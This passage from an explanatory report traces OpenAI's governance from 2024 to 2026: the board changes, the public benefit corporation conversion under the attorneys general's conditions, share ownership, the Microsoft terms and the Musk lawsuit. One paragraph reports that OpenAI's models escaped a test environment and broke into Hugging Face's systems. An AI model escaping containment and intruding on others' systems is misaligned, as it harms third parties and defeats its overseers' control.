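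OpenAI never published a full report of the inquiry, though many employees and executives had expected one, according to The New Yorker. OODA Loop wrote at the time that the lawyers had submitted a report, while OpenAI said only that the lawyers had briefed the special committee several times. Altman later said that the directors who joined the board after the inquiry had been briefed on it orally, but a person involved disputed this. If that person is right, some of the directors supervising Altman did not hear the full findings about why their predecessors had stopped trusting him.

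### Back on the board

Between November and March, Altman ran OpenAI without a seat on the board. The board had only three members, so under the 2016 rules any two of them could have dismissed him.

On the day it released the summary, the board announced that Altman would rejoin it. It said it had unanimously concluded that he and Brockman were the right leaders for OpenAI. It also adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

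Three other directors joined the board with Altman: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. OpenAI emphasised their experience of running large organisations and dealing with regulators. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI during these events, later testified that she had worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

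The board now had seven members, so four votes could again remove Altman if the old rules still applied. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him in November, only D'Angelo was still on the board.

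## The public benefit corporation and Altman's position since, 2024 to 2026

Altman remained chief executive and a director after March 2024 while OpenAI restructured. In October 2025 it replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The first version of the restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit board's power over Altman's job.

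### The plan of December 2024

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who valued it at $157 billion. On 27 December OpenAI (2024) wrote that it would again have to raise more than it had imagined, and that investors on this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It proposed a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own some of the shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

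Shareholders normally elect a corporation's directors, and the directors choose the chief executive. As one shareholder among several, the nonprofit would have lost the power to dismiss Altman on its own. OpenAI considered the existing structure flawed because the board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". In 2019, OpenAI had advertised that restriction as one of its safeguards.

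Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the proposal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He asked how OpenAI would distribute voting rights, and worried that having a well-funded nonprofit alongside it would let the business become a "normal company".

An open letter, "Not For Private Gain", asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. Its signatories argued that the nonprofit could serve its mission better by keeping control of OpenAI than by giving it up for any number of shares. Press reports in January 2025 had put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) later estimated that this was between 9 and 19 per cent of the company.

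The attorneys general had power over the conversion. Delaware law has the attorney general represent a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review on 9 October 2024, after the first news of the conversion.

### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all (OpenAI, 2025). Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and holding "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) credits the change to the officials' "engagement and prompting". Either of them could have gone to court, so their objections probably mattered more than OpenAI's wording suggests.

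Altman wrote to employees that day that "OpenAI is not a normal company and never will be", but also that OpenAI would remove its profit cap. He argued that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies".

That argument is weak, because a cap only limits enormous returns and never takes effect if competition keeps profits modest. OpenAI gave a more convincing reason in December, which was that the investors it needed wanted ordinary shares.

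The reversal did not satisfy the critics. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the same day that the lawsuit would continue, and the "Not For Private Gain" campaigners sent the attorneys general a further list of concerns a week later. OpenAI (2025) wrote to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, on 15 May in reply to another petition against its plans. It said that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations" and that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts", but it did not answer every argument in detail.

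### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025, as Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone*. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Both attorneys general agreed not to object, subject to conditions set out in full in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

The Foundation's control rests on a special class of shares, Class N. While the Foundation holds these shares, it alone can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or create most other kinds of shares that carry a vote for directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares. It must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or to any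 material cut in the shares' rights.

When deciding safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits only on the Foundation's board and attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as an observer.

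Not For Private Gain judged this a substantial improvement on the December plan but a "significant downgrade" from the old structure, in which the nonprofit managed the business directly and its mission came first in every decision. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's removal in 2023 is an obvious counterexample, though his return within five days supports Weissman's claim.

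OpenAI's general answer came from Taylor, who said the new structure kept "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". KPBS (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked what would preserve the Foundation's independence.

### Who owns OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the division of shares at completion. New investment has since reduced the Foundation's and Microsoft's percentages.

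| Holder | October 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22.5% |
| Microsoft | about 27% | 23.3% |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | 54.2% |

The Foundation's and Microsoft's stakes fell by almost the same proportion, as happens when a company issues new shares, so they may not have sold any. A funding round that closed in March 2026 valued OpenAI at $852 billion, which would make the Foundation's 22.5 per cent worth about $192 billion.

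At the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, about $167 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The rights are presumably the Foundation's warrant, a contract that will give it more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

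Without a cap, an investor whose $10 million grows to $3 billion keeps all of it, including the $2 billion that would once have gone to the nonprofit. The Foundation gains instead from the rise in the value of its own shares and, if the share price rises enough, from the warrant.

Whether that was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Its old stake was reportedly about 2 per cent, plus everything above the caps. The following comparison assumes that the other 98 per cent all carried the 100-fold cap. If every stake grew 300-fold, the nonprofit would have received its 2 per cent and two-thirds of the rest, or about 67 per cent of the total. If stakes grew 100-fold or less, it would have received only the 2 per cent, compared with the 26 per cent it held in October 2025. Excluding the warrant, the two arrangements pay the nonprofit the same if stakes grow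 about 132-fold.

Later investors had much lower caps, which brings that point closer. OpenAI has published neither the caps nor the number of shares the warrant could yield, so outsiders cannot check whether the Foundation received fair value. Jennings's office did hire a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyze the deal. Not For Private Gain also warned that a warrant tied to a tenfold rise gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed, although the Foundation's committee is supposed to be able to stop a release.

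### Who can dismiss Altman now

Altman sits on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI, the Foundation had eight directors before the additions of July 2026: Taylor, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Kolter, Altman, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi. All but Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board.

In July 2026 two bank chiefs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined the boards of the Foundation and the company, both of which Taylor chairs (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. If nobody has left, the Foundation now has eleven directors and the company has nine.

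Altman can therefore lose his job in two ways. Five of the company's nine directors could dismiss him, as a majority of a corporation's board ordinarily can. Alternatively, six of the Foundation's eleven directors could replace the company's directors with people willing to dismiss him. Altman is the only executive on either board, so the outside directors could do either without his vote.

But nine of the eleven Foundation directors also sit on the company's board, so the Foundation would mostly be overruling its own members. The attorneys general tried to reduce this overlap by requiring a second Foundation-only director, besides Kolter, within a year. Christiano's appointment appears to meet Delaware's version of the condition. California's is stricter because it requires a director who was already serving in October 2025 to sit only on the Foundation's board.

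Shareholders also have a small say in who sits on the company's board, which they lacked before. Not For Private Gain found from OpenAI's corporate filings that shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote, reaching two-thirds would require either the Foundation's support or the votes of Microsoft and most of the other investors and employees. Shareholders could remove Altman from the board this way, but only the Foundation could fill his seat, and he would not automatically stop being chief executive. He ran OpenAI without a board seat for more than three months after his return in 2023.

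The safety committee cannot dismiss Altman, but it can stop him from releasing a model. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back.

That July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether the committee knew of earlier failures, and found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. The committee's part-time members depend on the company for information, much as the directors in 2023 depended on Altman.

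Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

### The new terms with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their partnership agreement on the day the restructuring closed. An independent panel of experts, rather than the nonprofit board alone, would have to verify any claim to have reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now included AGI.

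Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft gave up its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware and its role as exclusive cloud provider, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

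OpenAI and Microsoft revised the terms again in April 2026. They dropped the AGI provision, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue it earned from OpenAI's technology. Microsoft gained the first right to supply OpenAI's cloud services, but OpenAI could buy them elsewhere if Microsoft lacked the capacity.

These changes removed a safeguard, which also removed Altman's conflict of interest over when to declare AGI. In 2026 he said he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI, for internal use, by the end of the year. Under the 2019 terms, that forecast would have threatened Microsoft's access to the technology, but by 2026 it had no effect on the contract.

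### Musk v. Altman

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024 and filed a new case in federal court that August. He accused OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and others of breaking the founding agreement by putting profit ahead of safety. In November 2024 he asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to block the restructuring while the case went on. At a hearing in February 2025 she called his claim of irreparable harm a stretch.

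In April 2025 twelve former employees asked the court to hear them in Musk's case against OpenAI. One called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to staff about how much he knew about OpenAI making departing employees promise never to criticise it. OpenAI countersued Musk the same month, alleging that he was using bad-faith tactics to slow it down for his own benefit. Bonta declined to join Musk's case.

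On 1 May 2025 the judge dismissed Musk's claims of false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty. She let him pursue claims for fraud and for unjust enrichment, meaning that OpenAI and its executives had allegedly gained unfairly at his expense. After the attorneys general approved the restructuring that October, Toberoff said they "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

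Musk widened his demands in April 2026, weeks before the trial. He asked the court to reverse the restructuring, remove Altman from the board and give any damages to OpenAI's charity rather than to Musk himself. A court order would have been a new threat to Altman, because OpenAI's employees and investors could not have overturned it as they had the board's decision in 2023.

The jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued after the three-year legal limit had passed. Altman kept his posts and the restructuring stood. Because the verdict was about timing, the jury did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to Musk or had unfairly enriched themselves or the company.

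### Altman's job in 2026

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had submitted a draft filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for an initial public offering of its shares. It said a listing "could be a while" because some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety work. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported his view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves.

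A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, since the Class N shares can survive it. In a Vanity Fair interview published on 5 October, Altman promised, "We will still have a nonprofit that governs us," according to Dina (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*. He also said that if the share price fell because OpenAI missed its profit targets, "then it falls". In September, Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that both the Foundation's powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would outlast a listing. The committee's rights are less certain to do so, because they rest on a contract that OpenAI has not published.

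Altman also gave up much of the daily management but kept his title. Fidji Simo had joined the board with him in March 2024 and later left it to run OpenAI's product and business operations. She stepped down in July 2026 to recover from a chronic illness (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI Executive Fidji Simo Steps Down To Focus On Recovery*, 2026). Other senior executives left during the year, and Brockman, OpenAI's president, took over much of their work. In August The Verge described him as the boss of day-to-day operations, with Altman still chief executive (quoted in Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Brockman has not regained the board seat he lost in 2023, so Altman remains the only executive with a vote on either board.

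Altman still holds no direct equity in OpenAI. He told Vanity Fair that he had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment. He said turning down shares had been a mistake, because most people do not think about the world that way, and called having no equity a "big trust-destroying thing". Asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true", then described wanting the most interesting and most impactful job in the world.

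The California memorandum does not prevent OpenAI from giving Altman shares now. It requires most of the company's directors to be independent, and Altman, as an executive, does not count as independent. It leaves pay to a committee entirely of independent directors, which would therefore decide on any grant of shares.
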